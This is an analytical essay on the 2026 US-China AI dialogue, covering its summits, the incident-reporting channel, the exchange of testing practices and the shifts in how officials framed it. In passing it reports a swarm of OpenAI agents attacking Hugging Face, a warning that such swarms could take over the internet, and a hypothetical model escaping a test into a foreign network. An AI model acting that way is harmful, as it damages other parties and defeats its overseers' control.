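Official contact resumed with Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Days before he left, American officials told reporters that they would raise unspecified concerns about AI, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. They also said they would explore opening a new channel for regular talks on AI. Anthropic had by then warned of the global cyber risk from its Mythos model. Analysts told AFP that Trump and Xi were also both worried about autonomous weapons and biological weapons designed with AI.

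Three officials described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke first. On 14 May, while Trump was still in Beijing, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

Trump was vaguer the next day. "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails," he told reporters on Air Force One. When someone asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

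The Chinese Foreign Ministry made the most definite statement. On 19 May its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". He talked about AI's development and governance and the progress of civilisation, and did not mention non-state actors in the remarks AFP quoted.

Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors was the most concrete of the three and the hardest to achieve. Anyone, including criminals, can download an open-weight model. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, and the American action plan encourages open models too. A protocol would have to restrict what developers may publish or cover only closed models such as Mythos, where the main problem is theft.

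Chips came up again, as they had in Geneva, but this time the American side hoped for sales, since Chinese companies were not buying the H200. Trump, who had added Nvidia's Jensen Huang to his delegation at the last minute, said afterwards that the Chinese had chosen not to approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own", though he thought "something could happen on that".

The dialogue was slow to start. In July, former American officials were still arguing that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a sensible reason to talk to a rival one doesn't trust, although Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings. On 7 September, the Chinese government said only that the two sides were in communication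 about AI, according to a headline on the state-run site China.com.cn.

### New York, 20 September 2026

The first round came four months after Beijing confirmed the plan, as part of the trade talks that preceded Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part, and the two sides expected the talks to last all day, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

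Both sides spoke positively of the talks but said almost nothing about their content. Bessent called them successful and said they had focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The Chinese account described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

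Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States proposed that the two governments alert each other to incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side later said that time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. This account comes from 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which reprints a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to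 China's state broadcaster.

### Washington, 24 and 25 September 2026

Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its account first, and the White House had not issued one by the following morning (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The early record of what both men said about AI therefore comes from the Chinese government.

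In that account, Xi said the two countries might compete but could cooperate even more. He said they could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", which had to stay under human control. According to the ministry, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen their cooperation on it. This does not sound much like Trump, who had posted a few hours earlier that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The ministry may have made him sound more cooperative than he was, or he may have been more accommodating in private than in public.

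The agreements themselves appeared late on 25 September in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). China published its version the next day as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both texts, which are very close:

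| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |
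| Meaning of "incident" | Not given | Not given |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China kept calling it AI in its own list. The difference over the date could matter more, since a meeting in October would fit the American wording but not the Chinese one.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This project is separate from the AI talks, and the published sentence does not mention AI. Unlike the militaries, the AI negotiators did not promise a formal document.

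Chinese officials welcomed the outcome and called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

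### Who leads the dialogue

On 24 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leads for the dialogue and said that follow-up would also go through the trade consultations, CCTV News reported. According to Beijing Daily, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge.

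This is a big change from Geneva, where, in Scott Singer's view, the two delegations were badly matched. The leads in the new dialogue are well matched and senior enough to give orders to other officials. They also meet often, which the Geneva delegates did not.

But neither negotiator is an expert on AI, and both also negotiate about tariffs. Either could withhold cooperation on AI to get something else, or offer it as a concession. This is a real risk because the administration had already made the H20 chip part of a trade deal in 2025. A trade dispute over soybeans, for example, could also delay a meeting about AI models escaping human control.

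Bessent's department also helped write the rule that restricts Chinese companies' access to rented American chips. The administration issued it on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent evidently saw no need to relax the controls to keep the dialogue going.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, and the Treasury released his prepared text. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

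Bessent expected the two governments to share what works best for testing advanced models before release, and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also described the incident channel in more detail than the White House had in September. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models".

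The American and Chinese governments could exchange AI testing practices without sharing models or scores. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, testers have to choose realistic tasks, decide how many attempts to allow and whether to remove the model's safeguards, and judge what level of success is dangerous. Testers from the two countries could compare how they make these choices. Both countries have institutions that do such work, CAISI in the United States and CAICT in China, and NIST has already published some of its methods for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

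Tests for biological weapons would be much harder to share. A good set of questions about making a pathogen would show an attacker what they need to know, so neither government is likely to share one. The same goes for tests that use unpublished software flaws. The exchange might therefore work best on hijacking and on models that act against their users' wishes, and worst on the weapons that CAISI's mandate emphasises.

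Sharing good practices also does not oblige developers to follow them. Two weeks after the speech, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The United States would find it hard to discuss such a duty because its own pre-release testing is voluntary.

Bessent also set limits, saying that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China and that the two countries' interests and approaches to each challenge would not always align. Michael Kratsios had set a firmer limit in September, when he wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. Together, their statements left room for the two governments to share information and warn each other, but very little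 room for common rules.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent made the most important claim about AI. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

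The agreement's scope is unclear because he described it in three different ways. In the sentence quoted above, he spoke of "any" military decision. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. If a general ordered an attack with drones that choose their own targets, it would comply with the last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would probably violate the first.

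Bessent did not explain what "involved" means either. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person watches a screen and can stop the machine. In a fast engagement, a person with two seconds to object to a computer's choice would be involved in the decision but have little control over it.

The Chinese account does not confirm the military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said, since control over AI would include control over military AI. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry had attributed almost the same words to Xi in September, before any report of an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua attributed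 the remark to Xi alone and did not mention weapons or military decisions. It quoted Trump on Taiwan and on relations in general but not on AI.

China may have agreed to the principle and preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a specific commitment. The evidence doesn't show which happened. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is much better documented, because the White House published its wording and the official Chinese summary reportedly included the point. If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen agreement covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement, but the evidence for it is a television interview.

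An even weaker claim from Shenzhen comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. It also says that Trump described their shared interest in superintelligence without explaining what the word meant. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is no more specific than Trump's similar remark on the plane from Beijing in May.

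### What the two governments have committed to

None of these commitments is binding. A fact sheet is a government's own summary of a meeting, and a government that ignores one risks embarrassment but breaks no treaty. They differ in how well the public can know what they are:

| Commitment | Written | Public | Defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Yes, in each government's own announcement | Yes | The general subject and the month of the next exchange |
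| Incident channel | Yes, in each government's own announcement | Its existence is, its procedures are not | No |
| Exchange of testing practices | In Bessent's prepared speech, as something he expected | Yes, on the American side | No list of dangers or methods |
| Humans in military decisions | Known from Bessent's interview | In his words only | No, because "major" and "involved" are open |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Known from a press report | The phrase only | No |

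The two governments documented the dialogue and the channel best, and these commitments also require the least of them. A government can attend every meeting of the dialogue without changing any policy. The statement on military decisions, which could restrict how armed forces use weapons, has the weakest documentation of the commitments officials have described.

### What an alert would have to report

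Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* adds that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz reports that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone."

The comparison with a nuclear hotline makes the incident channel look better than it is. Leaders use a nuclear hotline to explain their intentions in emergencies that both governments can usually see, such as a missile test or a clash between armies. An AI incident may be invisible to the other side, so the government making the call would have to disclose that one of its own companies had lost control of a product. That could reveal how capable the product was, and it would invite blame.

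Beijing in particular would hesitate to send a warning about a faulty model if the warning could be used to promote American models. When CAISI found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models, Lutnick used the findings to tell people to avoid those models. The two governments could reduce this fear by agreeing to keep alerts confidential, but the public would then have trouble finding out whether the channel was working.

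Officials have hinted at several definitions:

- The American proposal in New York covered incidents that count as threats to national security.
- Bessent's speech covered serious incidents that involve a country's own models.
- The Chinese post about the November agenda emphasised models that escape or go out of control.

The choice would affect whether China had to report an attack like the break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Under Bessent's wording, China might have had to warn the United States because the attack involved a Chinese model. Under the American proposal, the duty to warn would depend on whether an attack on Korean banks threatened American or Chinese security. If the channel covers only models that escape control, China would have had nothing to report, because the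 model was apparently following the attacker's instructions. The Chinese government might also have learned of the attack from the news, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot see who is running it.

A clearer case would be an American model that breaks out of a test in California and enters a Chinese company's network. Even then, Washington could only pass on what it knew, and developers no longer have to report their safety tests to the federal government. A company might prefer to fix the problem before telling the government, which would make the warning much less useful.

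The Yuyuan Tantian post sets out the questions more thoroughly than any American statement has. Before they can write complicated rules, it argues, the governments must agree on what a "major risk" is and which kinds of behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. Then they have to settle:

- which incidents a government must report
- how soon it must do so
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report

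Neither government has mentioned a penalty, so an answer to the last of these questions would go well beyond anything they have announced. The post also gives a good reason to report incidents even when the immediate danger has passed. Reports build a collection of past cases, without which it is hard to learn how such failures develop.

The post's last proposal is to give more countries a voice in discussions of AI, because the consequences will affect everybody. This is likely to meet American resistance, and Kratsios would probably regard it as the drift toward global governance that he warned against. The post also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could try cooperation first if the federal government is slow. A state can gain some experience that way, but it can't operate a channel between two national governments.

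### The November round and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Caixin wrote in a caption to Abiri's article that the next dialogue was scheduled for that month, but did not report that it had taken place.

Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Xinhua reported that Xi raised AI's safety risks with Trump there. The two governments might count that conversation as the promised exchange, depending on how strictly they define it. A working session would normally produce some record, such as a list of participants or a date for the next session, but the published accounts of Shenzhen quoted here contain neither.

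Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reports that the decisions left for that meeting appear to be about the planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce, which expires in January, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

The G20 itself is unlikely to make progress on AI, since the United States has asked its members not to try to govern the technology, according to Stan. Bessent and He could still agree between themselves in Miami on the meaning of "incident", if discussing tariffs leaves them enough time.

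## Whether the talks changed the framing

The talks changed how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about China and AI much more than they changed how Trump did. By November 2026 Bessent, who led the American side, was describing risks that the two countries share, which American officials had hardly ever done in 2025. Two days after the first round of talks, Trump told the United Nations that AI was a contest somebody would win, and he still opposed international rules when he went to Shenzhen to see Xi.

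### Bessent's argument in May

In May, Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China, which the administration had promised to beat, because "we are in the lead", as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He said the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though he granted that they had a very advanced industry. He called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and thought the American lead was the reason China wanted to talk about guardrails at all.

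This is partly an argument that a country that is ahead can propose rules without looking weak and has a better chance of writing them. Bessent said the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" on AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The AI Action Plan also aimed to set the world's standards, but it proposed to do so by selling American products.

His account of China's motives is less convincing. A country that is behind may well want limits on its rival, but it may also refuse any rule that would keep it in second place. Sullivan says Beijing tended to see Biden's proposals that way, and the United States was also ahead at that time. The size of the lead was also in dispute. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had estimated it at about eight months, while the Fudan researchers cite a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only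 2.7 per cent on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes.

Under a safety framing, the danger is the reason to talk, regardless of who is ahead. Bessent started from the American lead, so he was justifying the talks in terms of dominance. But he also named the danger that "non-state actors" would get hold of powerful models. The Fudan researchers point out that this shifted the subject from military rivalry towards a threat both governments could acknowledge.

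But they go too far in claiming that Washington had publicly accepted China as an equal for the first time. Bessent called the two countries "the two AI superpowers", but he also said China was substantially behind.

The planned agenda may have been broader than his remarks. The Wire China says American media reported three AI topics for the Beijing summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Officials did not confirm the list. If the list was accurate, the administration was already willing in May to discuss unintended behaviour by AI models, a danger the action plan does not include among its national security risks.

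### Trump and the calls for a slowdown

A debate in the United States forced Trump to take a position on AI safety in September, before Xi's visit. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a widely shared warning that AI could end the world if it grew out of control. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI division and SpaceX supported a coordinated slowdown, as did more than 1,000 researchers in a recent statement, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar's *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026).

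Reporters asked Trump about it the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also argued that winning would help with the risks. The headline of ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) mentioned his worry about losing the edge over China.

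On 14 September he went further, writing on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Boak's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Trump's argument from the race with China deserves a serious answer, because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful one. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and he asked the government for help with "international coordination". The second reply is stronger, because if fear of China is the reason not to slow down, an agreement with China would make slowing down less risky. Trump was about to host the one person who could make such an agreement for China. No published account of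 the September talks mentions such a proposal from either government.

### "Super intelligence" at the United Nations

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, two days after Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026) reports that Trump said American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China, according to Fox News. Stan warns that news outlets' versions of the speech differ in places. Trump also boasted of removing "every single unnecessary regulation", according to Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*, but he was talking about business in general.

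Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people, the kind that most worries those who fear losing control of AI. Trump used the word as a compliment and applied it to all AI, including ordinary software. The new name therefore doesn't signal any new concern about safety, and it makes the distinction between such hypothetical systems and ordinary AI harder to express. A diplomat who proposes a rule on "super intelligence" could now mean only the most dangerous future systems or any AI, including a customer service chatbot.

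Trump admitted that AI "brings challenges", as every major new technology does. But according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), he compared people who warn that AI will "kill us all" to people who had warned about global warming, and said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures in an appeal that neither China nor the United States had signed.

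Kratsios had told the Security Council almost the same thing a year earlier, so the administration's position on global rules had not changed. Trump had become less cooperative in one respect, since in his 2025 speech he had offered to lead an international effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

### What Trump opposed in Shenzhen

Trump repeated his opposition to AI rules on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. He said AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that these required great care. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI".

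Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives a Turkish version of the sentence in which Trump opposed any "globalist" regulation, not "robust" regulation. Opposition to "robust" regulation would cover strict American laws as well, whereas "globalist" would leave Congress and the White House free to act. "Globalist" seems more likely, since he had used the word at the UN and the two words are easy to confuse when heard. It would also leave room for a deal between two governments, provided that no international body ran it.

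Xi asked that day for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks. China's Foreign Ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi, but it described no safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As in September, the ministry described Trump as more cooperative than he sounded in public.

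### Five questions for four texts

The table compares two American texts from 2025 with two from 2026 on the same questions. The fact sheet is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The table covers only its passage on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes.

| Question | Vance in Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Fact sheet, September 2026 | Bessent's speech, November 2026 |
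|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a risk that both countries share? | No, the dangers come from adversaries | No, though biological weapons and cyberattacks would threaten both | Only in general terms, as "risks and benefits" and "incidents" | Yes, including a misunderstanding between the two systems |
| Is China a possible partner? | No, he warned other countries against such partners | No, only allies are | Yes, for talks and warnings | Yes, but with "no illusions" |
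| Is US leadership the aim? | Yes, along with economic opportunity | Yes, as "global dominance" | Not in this passage | Not in press reports of the speech, though he had stressed it in May |
| Is there any limit on development? | No | No | No | No, only human judgment over how people use AI |
| Is there a body to act? | No | At home, mainly CAISI | Yes, a dialogue and an incident channel, neither with any powers | The same dialogue and channel |

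The administration's biggest change was its willingness to treat China as a partner in talks about risks. Its position on limiting development changed least, and it did not accept any restriction on what American companies may build.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2025 texts because they were written for different purposes. A government announcing an agreement with a guest is unlikely to say that it intends to defeat him. The omission of American leadership from a few sentences in the fact sheet is therefore weak evidence that the aim had changed, particularly as Trump had spoken to the UN about winning only three days earlier. Bessent's speech is weak evidence for a similar reason, since he gave it at a dinner for people who work on relations with China.

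A mention of a risk shared with China is better evidence that the talks changed the framing. The White House could have mentioned one in the biosecurity section of its 2025 action plan without giving anything up, but it didn't.

### Three ways to read the change

The administration probably did not abandon the dominance framing. Trump said in public more than once in September that winning was what mattered, and his administration tightened the controls on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The best evidence that it did abandon the framing is the contrast between the action plan, in which the White House proposed no talks with China, and Bessent's speech 16 months later. There is also the Chinese account of the September summit, according to which Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity".

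The talks may be a gesture that changed nothing. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes Xi's visit to Washington as "marked more by pomp than substance" and contrasts Trump's dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's more measured tone. The two governments have not said what counts as an incident, and the November round may not have taken place.

One reason to doubt this reading is that Bessent spent part of the pre-summit negotiations on the incident channel when he also had tariffs to settle. He did not need the channel to produce a friendly summit, and it could embarrass the administration if a serious incident happens and nobody uses it.

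The evidence best fits the view that officials added talks about risk while keeping the race as the main idea. Bessent said nearly the same in May. The Fudan researchers, writing from the Chinese side, similarly say that the Beijing summit changed how the two governments frame and manage their rivalry but not its basic dynamics. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, also concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future contact would be about managing tensions and limiting risks. Heritage was writing about the whole relationship, of which AI was a small part, but its agreement with the Fudan researchers is still notable because their sympathies are so different.

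This reading also has a weakness. It could fit almost any mixture of tough talk and meetings, so it needs a test. If the administration gave up some of the American lead for the sake of safety, for example by accepting a limit on training that also bound China, the race would no longer be the main idea. If the dialogue never produced a working session, the talks would look like a gesture after all.

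The two governments also disagree about the purpose of the talks. In June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain". It accused some Americans of a "zero-sum mentality", citing limits on investment, chips and cloud computing, according to Tian's *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (2026). Beijing, then, saw those American restrictions as part of the problem that cooperation should solve, while Bessent wanted talks that left them in place.

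*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the result of the May summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". Though the phrase refers to the U.S.-China relationship in general, it also describes the AI dialogue well. The ambiguity let the two governments start talking, but it will be less useful when they have to decide what to report to each other.

### Why the talks came in 2026

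Anthropic's Mythos model is the best explanation for the timing of the May agreement. Bessent told Fox Business before the Beijing summit that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of large-scale attacks on American banks and urged the financial sector to prepare. A threat to banks would obviously concern a treasury secretary, and it also explains why he talked about criminals and other non-state actors rather than, for example, autonomous weapons.

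Mythos was an American model, but it led Washington to seek talks with Beijing because, according to Singer, Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities and could do the same damage anywhere. The House committees' November report on Zhipu's model showed fairly quickly that he was right. Singer adds that China had also become more serious about extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for them, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his company's.

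AI incidents at American companies explain the September agreement better than the May one. The most prominent was in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet". Two months after the attack, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. In May, Bessent had talked about keeping models away from the wrong people, which would not stop a model from misbehaving in its own developer's hands. But if American media were right about the May agenda, officials were already considering unexpected behaviour by models, and the attack only made the issue more urgent.

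Trade bargaining explains who led the talks and when they met. Bessent and He were already negotiating tariffs, and the leaders needed topics for a series of planned summits. But Trump and Xi's October 2025 trade deal led to no AI dialogue. The trade relationship gave officials a convenient place to discuss AI, but their reason for doing so seems to have been the models themselves.

Public pressure fits the dates less well than the other explanations. The company heads called for a slowdown in mid-September, but Reuters had already reported in July that the two governments would hold talks on the risks of frontier models before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump also responded to the pressure by denying that there was much to worry about. The pressure may have made him more willing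 to announce something on AI on 25 September, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months earlier, so the partnerships cannot have caused it. Each side credited its own strength for the other's interest in talking, which is a good reason to discount both accounts.

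A change of personnel may also have made the administration's tone seem to shift more than it did. David Sacks, who had spoken for the White House on AI in 2025, left his post as its AI and cryptocurrency adviser in March 2026 and moved to a presidential advisory council. The Fudan researchers think this is partly why Bessent became the main American voice on AI during the Beijing summit. Those who had spoken in 2025 and were still commenting on AI changed much less. Sacks defended minimal regulation in September, as Romoser and colleagues report, and Kratsios was still rejecting global governance.

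### AI policy at home in 2026

The administration's domestic policy also changed somewhat, as one would expect if it had become more worried about dangerous models. In May, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, and Bessent revealed that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release their next models. The order on voluntary review, the temporary export controls on Anthropic's newest models and the accord with the industry had all followed by September.

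The administration had done nothing like this in 2025, and the controls on Anthropic went further than anything Biden did to a single developer on safety grounds. Most of these measures, like the talks with China, came within a few months after Mythos. That makes it less likely that the talks were only for show, because officials were acting on a similar worry at home, where they had no Chinese counterparts to please.

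Apart from the controls on Anthropic, nearly all the measures were voluntary, and Trump did not restore Biden's reporting requirement for the largest developers. So policy moved towards safety in how officials handled particular models, but the legal requirements for all developers hardly changed.

Trump's post about a strong president describes this arrangement fairly accurately. He wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may have meant the export controls, though Boak also mentions the Pentagon's attempt to label the company's models a security risk. A president who intervenes case by case can act faster than Congress, but companies cannot predict what he will object to. The protection also depends on his attention and on his relations with each company, which were bad in Anthropic's case.

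Trump avoided general rules on the grounds that they would make the United States lose its lead. China's experience doesn't support that argument very well. Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan argued that Trump's own AI order would not hold the country back, noting that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated the technology. Their success shows that a country can regulate AI and remain a serious competitor, though it doesn't prove that regulation helped them, and American rules might be more burdensome than Chinese ones.

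The lack of general AI rules in the United States also weakens Bessent's position in the dialogue, since China could fairly ask, before promising anything, what American developers are required to do.
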